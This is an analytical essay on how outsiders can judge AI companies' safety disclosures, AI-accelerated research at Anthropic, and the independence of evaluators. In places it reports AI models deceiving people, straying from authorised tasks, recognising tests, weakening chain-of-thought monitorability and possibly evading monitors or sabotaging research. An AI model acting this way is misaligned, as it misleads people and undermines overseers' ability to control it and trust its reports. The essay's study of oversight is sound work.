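OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

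An analyst could report the model's failure as fact because a named executive had confirmed it. But the details of its behaviour came without published test results, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the model was slightly or much more deceptive than the one already on sale.

Without the news reports, an outsider would have seen only that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, which is an ordinary gap. The only sign of an unreleased model would have been the missing number, 6.1. That is weak evidence, because OpenAI doesn't always release models in numerical order; GPT-4.1 came out after GPT-4.5.

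The case also shows a bias in any history of AI safety based on system cards. Companies write the cards for models they release, so the cards describe mostly models that passed. Counting them wouldn't reveal how many models a company had shelved. Yet the failures are the best evidence of how reliably a company's training produces a well-behaved model. The findings Mowshowitz listed from the GPT-6.2 card compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much OpenAI had improved on the version it shelved. Cancelling a release doesn't necessarily end internal deployment, so an analyst should ask whether staff still use the model.

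### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 is the most detailed outside account so far of a company's unreleased work. Anthropic gave METR model scores, staffing figures, surveys, data on each stage of training, its own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask for access to the unreleased models and did not receive it. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions.

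The published part of the analysis uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It works roughly like this:

1. METR dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.
2. It compared the rise in scores after October 2025 with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025. The newer trend was about 1.9 times as steep, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
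3. It varied the assumptions. The interval covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of models or the construction of the index. The wide range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lorica notes that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.
4. It weighed these results together with the interviews and the confidential data.

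The difficulty assumption matters so much because ability has no natural unit. If the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than the index assumes, the same scores represent more progress.

Most of the team estimated that the pace was about twice what it had been, though rates of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's plainest version of the finding, that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that a program or a language model can grade. It may not carry over to messier work, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

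METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, but this was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could disclose that a redaction existed and whether a finding depended on it. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic redacted heavily on the grounds that the details "could accelerate other AI developers", which is plausible, but readers can't check it. METR wrote that readers now had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

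The published benchmark analysis supports an acceleration of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, but the narrower estimate of "about twice" depends partly on trusting METR. An analyst who cites the report should therefore keep the two claims separate.

### Can twelvefold staff and twofold progress both be true?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that the staff's claim to be 12 times faster is compatible with progress only doubling. Cotra notes that models improve through both more training compute and better methods. Suppose total progress doubles while compute grows no faster than before. Methods must then improve three times as fast if they used to contribute half of the progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to contribute two-thirds.

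Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model treats the two as equally important, so without extra computing power, researchers' work must increase by the square of the speed-up in methods. To allow for uncertainty, she assumes that methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast, which requires 4 to 9 times as much work. She raises this to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

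That is close to the staff's 12, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR considered the Slack polls very loose evidence and squaring magnifies any error. If progress had sped up by only 1.4 times, and methods had previously contributed half of all progress, the same steps would give a speed-up in researchers' work of about 3 times before the final adjustment.

### A rival explanation from public data

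Part of the acceleration was visible without internal data. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist responded to METR's report by looking at each company's models in the ordinary Epoch index. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Reasoning training might therefore also explain Anthropic's later speed-up.

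This objection is serious because Epoch AI had already found acceleration on three of four public measures and linked it to reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. The objection would also help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies, since OpenAI's speed-up falls within METR's baseline period.

Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was the same before and after it. METR's data on newer unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more likely. But a new training method could also change the pace for good, so these data can't show whether nostalgebraist's explanation or METR's is correct. METR credits AI for the change, but its reasons are mostly redacted.

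Later data could help show why Anthropic's progress sped up. If reasoning training was the cause, its progress should stay at the new speed, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is increasingly doing the research, both companies' progress should speed up again.

Analysts should also look at companies separately, because combined growth can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

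### What outsiders could have known at each date

Anthropic's safety policy, in the version effective from July 2026, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. An outsider following the question through 2026 would have had these documents:

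| Date | What became public | What it supported |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report | Catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but Anthropic's evidence didn't establish that |
| August | Anthropic's next risk report: much faster research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Some acceleration, anywhere below two |
| 12 September | An essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress | The company's leadership took self-improvement seriously |
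| Late September | The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | A speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| 2 November | First amendment to the S-1: Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold | The company's own estimate was near two |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About two, with a wide range |
| 9 November | The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain |
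| 10 November | Second amendment to the S-1 | Anthropic had met the threshold, based on expectations |

In its May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before AI could do it entirely by itself, which became the main issue in the autumn. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence that appeared after the model's release.

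In August, outsiders could not see the private version of the new report. METR, which had access to it, later concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Even without that access, a careful reader could have noticed that "not yet by a factor of 2" fits an acceleration factor of either 1.2 or 1.97, and asked Anthropic for its central estimate and range.

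The November documents are consistent, although they appear to contradict each other. According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* ("Anthropic: may soon reach the threshold for AI significantly accelerating R&D") (杨, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the first amendment that it had not found any current model over the threshold and was still assessing the data. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the system card of 9 November concerned one model, while the filing a day later was based on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. The policy allows for either observation or expectation. Headlines that Anthropic had "crossed the line" were correct only with the qualification that the filing was based on expectation.

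Someone who read the policy closely could have reached a conclusion before the company announced its own. On 6 November Cotra compared the policy's wording with METR's public report, without seeing the redacted parts, and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced its decision four days later.

### Tracking changes to safety policies

A small change of wording in a safety policy can decide whether a company has to act. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. A month earlier, OpenAI had added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies published the new texts, but a reader without the old versions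 could easily have missed the changes.

The routine is simple:

1. Save a dated copy of each policy, risk report and system card, and also submit the page to a public web archive so that others can verify the copy.
2. Have a program check the pages daily and mark every added or deleted word. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, publishes a log of such changes.
3. Read the definitions first, then who makes the decision and what must follow from it. Replacing "will" with "may" matters more than a new introduction.
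4. Compare the date of the change with the company's next release. A requirement that becomes weaker a week before a model would have failed it deserves a question to the company.
5. Record what the company gives as its reason, and whether its own change log mentions the edit.

Reviews can also go out of date. METR published two versions of its May review, one covering Anthropic's February report as first issued and one covering the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. In November, Anthropic was considering a new version of its safety policy to preserve human control over the building of future models, so analysts should keep the July text for comparison.

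### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now shape what large AI developers disclose about safety:

| Rules | What the public gets | What goes only to officials |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework; material changes to it, with reasons, within 30 days; a report with each new frontier model, including summaries of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months; reports of critical safety incidents |
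| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | A framework and release reports similar to California's | Incident reports, generally within 72 hours |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | The full framework and model reports, including how the company uses the model to develop or oversee other models |

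California's fullest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing the protected information. The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary of training data.

These rules help analysts most with policy changes and release documents, and much less with internal deployment, because reports on it go to government offices. An analyst can ask for the public version, note whether a required document is late, and compare what a company publishes in different jurisdictions. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

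### Two proposals for better disclosure

The proposal by Charnock and colleagues, from April 2026, concerns models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research, creating training data or maintaining important systems. It covers such models even if customers can also use them. Companies would disclose four kinds of information:

- **Capabilities:** how the internal models relate to those on sale, how they score on a few benchmarks, and what share of the company's internal AI use they account for.
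- **Usage:** which tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process an expert reviews.
- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the models, and how it has tested whether they can fool the monitors.
- **Governance:** who may use them, what they may not do, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

The usage figures would be the most valuable to an analyst. If the share of training changes that a person reviews fell from 90% to 30% in a year, that would be far more informative than a statement that AI helps with coding. The proposed benchmarks are a weaker choice because one of them, SWE-Bench Pro, has many broken tasks.

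The companies object mainly that such details would help competitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the rest to regulators or trusted outsiders. That would protect trade secrets but leave independent analysts with documents much like Anthropic's August report, whose summary left out how close the estimate was to two.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, deal with a narrower subject. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it answers, and companies read it to catch misbehaviour. From 21 candidate measures they chose five:

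1. Whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check the basic design of the model.
2. How easily a person can follow the reasoning.
3. How well it matches what the model actually computed.
4. How often harmful behaviour gets past the monitor.
5. How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone.

Their audit of disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, updated to mid-October 2026, found that none reported all five. Each had been reported by at least one company, so all five can be disclosed. Even if all three companies reported all five, the numbers wouldn't be comparable, because the companies mostly use private tests and different methods. A reader can use the numbers to follow one company over time, if it keeps the same test, but not to rank the three.

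### Why the most open company can look worst

The press and a US senator criticized OpenAI after it disclosed that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The criticism was reasonable, but a company that never measured the problem would have avoided it. Davies and Bearman add that OpenAI released the model anyway, so bad publicity may not be enough to make companies preserve readable reasoning.

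Differences in what companies detect and disclose can reverse a comparison between them. In a made-up example, Company A's models misbehave 50 times in a month. Its monitors catch 80% of the cases, and it publishes all 40. Company B's models misbehave 100 times. Its monitors catch 20%, and it publishes half of those, or 10. Judged by published cases, Company A looks four times as bad as Company B, although its models misbehaved half as often.

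METR's finding has the same problem. Anthropic made headlines for speeding up while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. The assessment shows that Anthropic is moving quickly, but no outsider had comparable data from OpenAI or Google, so it can't show whether Anthropic is moving faster than its rivals. Public index scores suggest that it is moving faster than OpenAI, as nostalgebraist notes, but those scores cover only released models.

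An analyst can assume the worst about companies that stay silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 why this can work. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost and buyers assume the worst of those who don't, every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose it. AI companies don't meet these conditions. Disclosure can give away secrets, outsiders often can't verify it, and a company may be silent because it never ran the test. Assuming the worst would therefore be unfair to some companies, but assuming that silence means good results would reward companies for not testing.

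It is better to record a missing figure as unknown and to ask every company for the same figure. When a company does report incidents, the analyst should find out how many cases it examined and how many its monitors would have missed. Rankings should be based on tests that an outsider ran on all the companies' models, even if those tests cover less.

### What embedded evaluators could add

An evaluator embedded in a company can examine things that can't be examined through outside tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early examples. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, people from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

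The second visit also showed the limits of working on site. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly read the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Deeper access matters more as models learn to recognise tests. For that reason, Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outsiders need to study a model's internals as well as its answers. Evaluators inside a company could also compare test results with records of what the model did in real work.

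But access alone is not evidence (Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026). A report that finds nothing wrong is informative only if the evaluator would probably have found a problem if there were one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's monitoring has a serious flaw. If the evaluator would catch such a flaw 80% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to about 5%. If the evaluator would catch it only 10% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 18%.

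The evaluator must also be able to publish unfavorable findings. A company that chooses what to show the evaluator can influence the result without lying. After an earlier review of Anthropic, METR acknowledged that its own methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose terms that would make the results more useful. Evaluators would work continuously, have the same access as comparable employees, and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company would have to give reasons for refusing a request and publish its response to each recommendation, and it could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. By comparison, METR's November assessment covered a single period, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the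 report.

Independent analysts would find a few figures published regularly more useful than a long report with the important parts missing. Without revealing how to train a better model, evaluators could publish the number of weeks between a model's first wide internal use and its release, how many planned releases the company had cancelled, and how many requests for information it had refused.

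## Staying independent of the companies covered

Evaluators who work inside a company depend on it for access, and many people who judge AI from outside also have ties to the developers. Some get models early, some sell the companies advertising or testing, and some own shares or have friends on the staff. These ties give people a reason to judge a company leniently, but most documented cases establish only that a tie existed. Showing that someone was lenient requires evidence from their work, such as reviews that are regularly kinder than those by people without the tie.

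### Every's early reviews

The company Every publishes a daily newsletter about AI, and its staff get early access to new frontier models for reviews they call "vibe checks". It has about 30 people and also sells software built on such models, including an email assistant and a dictation app. Subscribers pay $20 a month for the journalism and software together. Every therefore needs the model developers' goodwill to review their models on time, and needs the models to run its products. The developers could also become competitors, since any of them could add a good dictation feature to its own app.

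In Platformer's *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief* (August 2026), Casey Newton asked Dan Shipper, Every's co-founder and chief executive, about Every's review of Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model that it said "impresses no one". Shipper replied that developers ask for Every's opinion before it publishes anything, because they would rather hear about faults early than from a crowd of users. He said they would probably prefer that Every didn't run a big piece about how bad a model is, and that conversations occasionally get heated, but he described no lasting damage. He also said that nobody wants to be too mean to friends, and that he sees Every as working with the companies to improve AI.

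This is one side's account, and a single critical review is weak evidence of independence. Suppose an unbiased reviewer would pan 30% of new models, and a reviewer anxious to stay on good terms with the companies would pan 15%. Over ten reviews, the first would pan at least one model 97% of the time, and the second 80%. A reader would learn more by comparing Every's verdicts on a dozen models with what paying users thought a month later.

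The ties also help readers, because a firm that runs its own products on a model soon learns where the model fails.

### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

Epoch AI got into trouble for keeping secret that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. Epoch published the benchmark in November 2024, with problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's score on it, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

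Many of the mathematicians learned about the funding only in January 2025, after a user of the forum LessWrong wrote about it. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

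Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was setting aside as a check. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

Even if OpenAI kept that promise, it had an advantage over rivals that lacked FrontierMath's questions and answers. It could test several versions of a model and pick the one that did best, or adjust its harness until the score rose. The 50 problems can reveal only heavy misuse. If a model scores about 25%, the difference between its scores on those 50 and on the other 250 has a standard error of 6.7 points, so a gap of less than 13 points could easily be chance.

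No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the benchmark's problems. Epoch also did not protect OpenAI, its funder. When it tested the released o3 itself, it published a score less than half as high as OpenAI's. Epoch did change its disclosure practices. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start, and it now states on the benchmark's page what OpenAI can see, so readers can give less weight to a narrow OpenAI lead on this test.

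### Customers, investors and sponsors

Artificial Analysis earns money from the industry it ranks. It sells subscriptions to businesses that need help choosing models, and AI companies pay it to run private tests, though its founders deny that anyone can buy a better result. One of its investors is Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI. That company's newsletter disclosed his stake in brackets in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, right after giving the new ranking. Two other early backers, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, went to work in 2025 for Meta, whose models are on the index.

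Outsiders can check a single score by rerunning the test. It is harder to check whether business ties influence which tests the firm includes in its index, because the firm could help a customer without altering any result, by adding a benchmark that suits the customer's models. When the index changes, an analyst can recalculate the ranking with the old weights and see who gained.

Sponsorship is easier to see. Anthropic's Claude sponsored the August interview in which Mowshowitz told Nathan Labenz how he uses AI. According to Cognitive Revolution's show notes, the conversation opens with Mowshowitz describing Claude Fable as his editor, and an advertisement for Claude follows after 14 minutes. The sponsor's deal was with the podcast, and Mowshowitz went on to say that Claude had "not covered itself in glory" either, though a suspicious listener might connect his opening remark with the advertisement.

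### Writers with a developer in the family or on the payslip

Some of the best-informed newsletter writers work for AI developers. Jack Clark, who writes *Import AI*, is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has a job and shares at stake. Dean Ball, who writes *Hyperdimensional*, is head of strategic futures at OpenAI. The day before the August interview, Ball posted that "with even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well", and Mowshowitz opened the interview by disagreeing.

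Knowing a writer's employer isn't enough to predict what he will say. Ball's view might be expected of an OpenAI employee, but he also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for a temporary slowdown, which Altman did not sign. Employment is a better guide to what a writer will leave out, since an employee can't publish confidential information and has little to gain from publicising the employer's failures. An analyst can safely use Clark's newsletter to find interesting papers, but should look for a second source when Clark writes about Anthropic, its rivals or laws that would affect them.

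Personal ties can matter as much as money. Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, and Newton discloses this at the start of his article on Every, where he also notes that the article mentions Anthropic. A reader who disagrees with his treatment of the company can take the tie into account without searching for an ethics page.

### Do evaluators have to please the companies?

Organisations that test models for danger often need the developer's permission to do their work. Labenz told Mowshowitz that leaders of these organisations had often said their main concern was staying on good terms with the companies so they would be invited back. He suggested that six to ten of the organisations bargain with the companies together, as unions do in professional sports.

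METR, the nonprofit that assessed Anthropic in the autumn, is funded mostly by donations. According to its website, it accepts no money from AI companies or donations from frontier companies' employees. It does use large amounts of free tokens that the companies provide. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because no provider can withdraw it at will during the funded period, but treats a company's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that standard, the companies have little control over METR's payroll but could disrupt some of its experiments by withdrawing the free tokens.

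Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computers, money and model access never had more than partial independence. This result partly follows from the definition of independence, which requires an evaluator to be able to continue without a provider's approval. But it identifies the right problem, since an evaluator who is free to publish a report may still lack the means to produce another one the next year.

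In May 2026, METR published a critical review of Anthropic's February risk report. Five months later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access, so the criticism did not end the relationship. However, METR had agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, and a smaller organisation might have had less room to object.

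METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes "efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". A reader commented that a footnote showed METR holding back unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships. METR stands by its claims and conclusions. But if it did come under pressure, the effect would be in what it left out, and readers can't easily check unpublished comparisons.

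A company's right to block publication causes a similar difficulty. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the METR review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. After its feedback, the reviewers changed some wording and improved a method, but they didn't change their conclusions. The disclosure is unusually open, but readers can't tell from published reviews how often a company uses its veto, because vetoed reviews never appear.

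### The Forum's standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, has tried to define independence in a standard called AEF-1. Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, founded and chairs the Forum, and its *Governance* page dates the standard to 4 December 2025. Under AEF-1, evaluators must have enough access to the model (at least the freedom to send it any prompt), enough computing power and time to explore, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of the results. The developer must not control the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest.

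In September 2026, after several chief executives had called for embedded evaluators, the Forum followed up with an open letter. More than 200 people have signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts. Frontier companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings.
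2. Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time and for narrow reasons.
4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unwelcome result.
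5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, except to customers' data.

Besides METR, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture had announced a multi-year partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would learn to use Claude. If that partnership is still running, Accenture doesn't meet the first condition. Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is a very large firm with many other partners, so whether it depends on Anthropic is debatable.

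### Bak-Coleman's objections

Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examined who funds the Forum's members and where their staff used to work. He found that rich investors in AI companies also fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that people move between all three. One member's chief executive had worked at OpenAI and at a philanthropic fund. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if BP and Shell had the same links to a group assessing their environmental record. He also criticizes METR under its own policy, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew every potential conflict would trust an assessment materially less.

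His second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), goes through AEF-1 clause by clause. These are some of the gaps he describes:

- The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. It doesn't ask about recent jobs, past consulting or job talks. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the autumn assessment, and the answer on the checklist was still "No".
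- The standard forbids control by the developer under assessment but doesn't expressly forbid control by its competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI.
- The standard doesn't deal with the hope of future access, which can make an evaluator cautious without any payment.
- Donors to an evaluator can own undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman is right about the checklist, but he doesn't show that any of the ties he cites changed a finding. He learned about the job talks from METR's own disclosures, so METR had told its readers more than the checklist required. In Goodfire's case, the announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control, and a rival's stake would be a motive to be too hard on OpenAI rather than too soft.

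The employment gap would be easy to close. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, counts interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The Forum could ask about the same period without excluding anyone, which matters because former employees know best where a developer's problems are likely to be. A better form can't fix the problem of future access. That would take guaranteed access, or enough rival evaluators and public attention that excluding one evaluator would hurt the developer.

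### Would users expose a flattering evaluation?

Mowshowitz is less worried than Labenz. He thinks METR is now so prominent that a company would hurt itself by shutting it out, and that developers want to know about their safety problems. He also argues that an overly favorable evaluation would soon be exposed, because users find out within days what a model is like. A credit agency, by contrast, can usually get away with overrating a risky bond, because most risky bonds still pay. His example is o3, which he calls a "lying liar". He says that if an evaluator had certified it as honest, people on X would have contradicted the evaluator in under 48 hours, and the 20 or so people who read system cards would have been fooled for a day and then angry with the company.

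Mowshowitz has a tie here too, because he has helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR lists the fund among its supporters, and the fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Anyone can test Mowshowitz's argument, so the tie is no reason to dismiss it.

Reading users' posts on X works well for finding common faults that users can see. If a model lies in one conversation in 100, and people have ten million conversations with it in the first two days, 100,000 of those contain a lie, and some will be posted on X. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would come up about once in that time, and the user might not recognise it.

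Users could not notice some faults, such as a model sabotaging research inside the company or the company's monitors missing most of the misbehaviour they are meant to catch. Only people with internal access could discover such problems, and they depend most on the company inviting them back.

An AI evaluation of a rare disaster, much like a bond rating, is hard to check against outcomes. Suppose an evaluator puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1% and the true risk is 5%. A year without a catastrophe is 99% likely under the first figure and 95% likely under the second, so it raises the odds in favour of the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.04. Ten such years would raise them by a factor of about 1.5. The public could therefore believe a flattering estimate for a decade and have almost no evidence against it.

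Exposing a problem also doesn't always hurt the company much. Mowshowitz himself said that people kept using o3 despite its lies because it was the best reasoning model available.

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examined what happens after an outsider finds a problem. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports and classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer. Of these, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one case led to binding action.

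The 86% could overstate the share of problems that companies ignored, because a company that quietly fixed a fault, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as having given no response. If companies had privately dealt with half of the 154, the share without a response would be 43%. Casper also signed the Forum's letter, and the study recommends formal rules of the kind the letter asks for, so he has a position in this debate, though not a stake in any company's score.

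Even with that allowance, the study is a problem for Mowshowitz's argument, which relies on publicity to keep companies and evaluators honest. If a company can usually leave a published finding unanswered, publicity puts less pressure on it. The study can't show whether evaluators soften their reports, because the 1,120 findings it covers don't include any that evaluators left out.

### Practical rules for an analyst

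An analyst who covers AI for a living can't avoid every tie to the companies, and would know less without any early access or contact with staff. The first rule is to disclose ties near the top of the article they affect, as Newton does. The disclosure should cover jobs, consulting and job talks within the past four years, shares held by the analyst or a partner, close friends and relatives at the company, and gifts such as free credits. Charnock and colleagues would require similar disclosures from embedded evaluators, on the model of financial auditors. They also warn that a developer can undermine the evaluators' work if it has too much control over their notes and records.

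Analysts who disclose a sponsor should say roughly how much of their income it provides, because a sponsor that provides 2% is easy to replace and one that provides 40% is not. Disclosure is not enough when an analyst is negotiating for a job at a company. The analyst should stop judging that company's models until the talks are over, even if this means missing a release.

The second rule is to publish the terms of access with the review. Readers need to know when the company provided the model, whether it was the version on sale, who else saw the draft, and whether the company could delay, change or block the article. If the company commented, the analyst should list the resulting changes. An analyst should refuse any contract that forbids disclosing the contract itself, because that clause caused the harm in Epoch's case.

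An analyst should keep at least one test that the companies cannot influence, using private tasks and an anonymous account. The analyst should decide in advance to publish the result for every major model, including those whose developers offer a friendly briefing, because a company could otherwise influence which results appear. If a developer withdraws early access after a bad review, the analyst loses a few days but can run the same test as soon as the model goes on sale.

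## Recording judgements and scoring forecasts

An analyst may publish hundreds of judgements a year, and the only way to tell how good they were is to compare them with what happened. That is hard to do from old articles. A sentence such as "Astra is probably cheaper in practice" specifies no settings, date or test, so its author could defend it whatever happened. A separate record with a short entry for each judgement works better.

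### What to write down

This made-up entry could date from the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 17 November 2026 |
| Claim | In ordinary office work, GPT-6.2 Astra costs less than half as much per completed task as Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Models and settings | Both through their makers' APIs, at default effort, with no fallback model |
| Source | OpenAI's announcement: 5% of Fable's cost on Agents' Last Exam (self-reported) |
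| Confidence | 65% |
| Test | 120 private tasks by 15 December; total bill divided by tasks passed |
| Would raise confidence | An outside tester finds that Astra uses less than half as many tokens |
| Would lower confidence | The 5% came mostly from cached text or a low effort setting |
| Updates | None yet |

The confidence has to be a number, because "probably" can mean anything from 55% to 90%. Writing down in advance what would change the judgement makes it harder to explain away unwelcome evidence. An entry should also state how to score the forecast if the test disappears. A survey of forecasts for 2025 included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category in April, so the question had no answer.

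The *AI 2027 Tracker* is a public record of this kind. It follows the predictions in "AI 2027", a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. Each prediction has a page with the original claim, the evidence for and against it, its status and the reasons for that status, links to first-hand sources, and what would change the status. AI agents gather evidence every week, but the maintainer personally approves each status change. Old versions stay visible.

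### Correcting the record

METR handled a mistake well in March 2026. It measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. On 3 March it recorded in its dated change log that it had corrected an error in regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explained the error, which had inflated some recent horizons, and put the correction at up to 20%. It also listed the other sources of uncertainty, so readers could see that the error was small compared with the usual margin of a factor of two either way.

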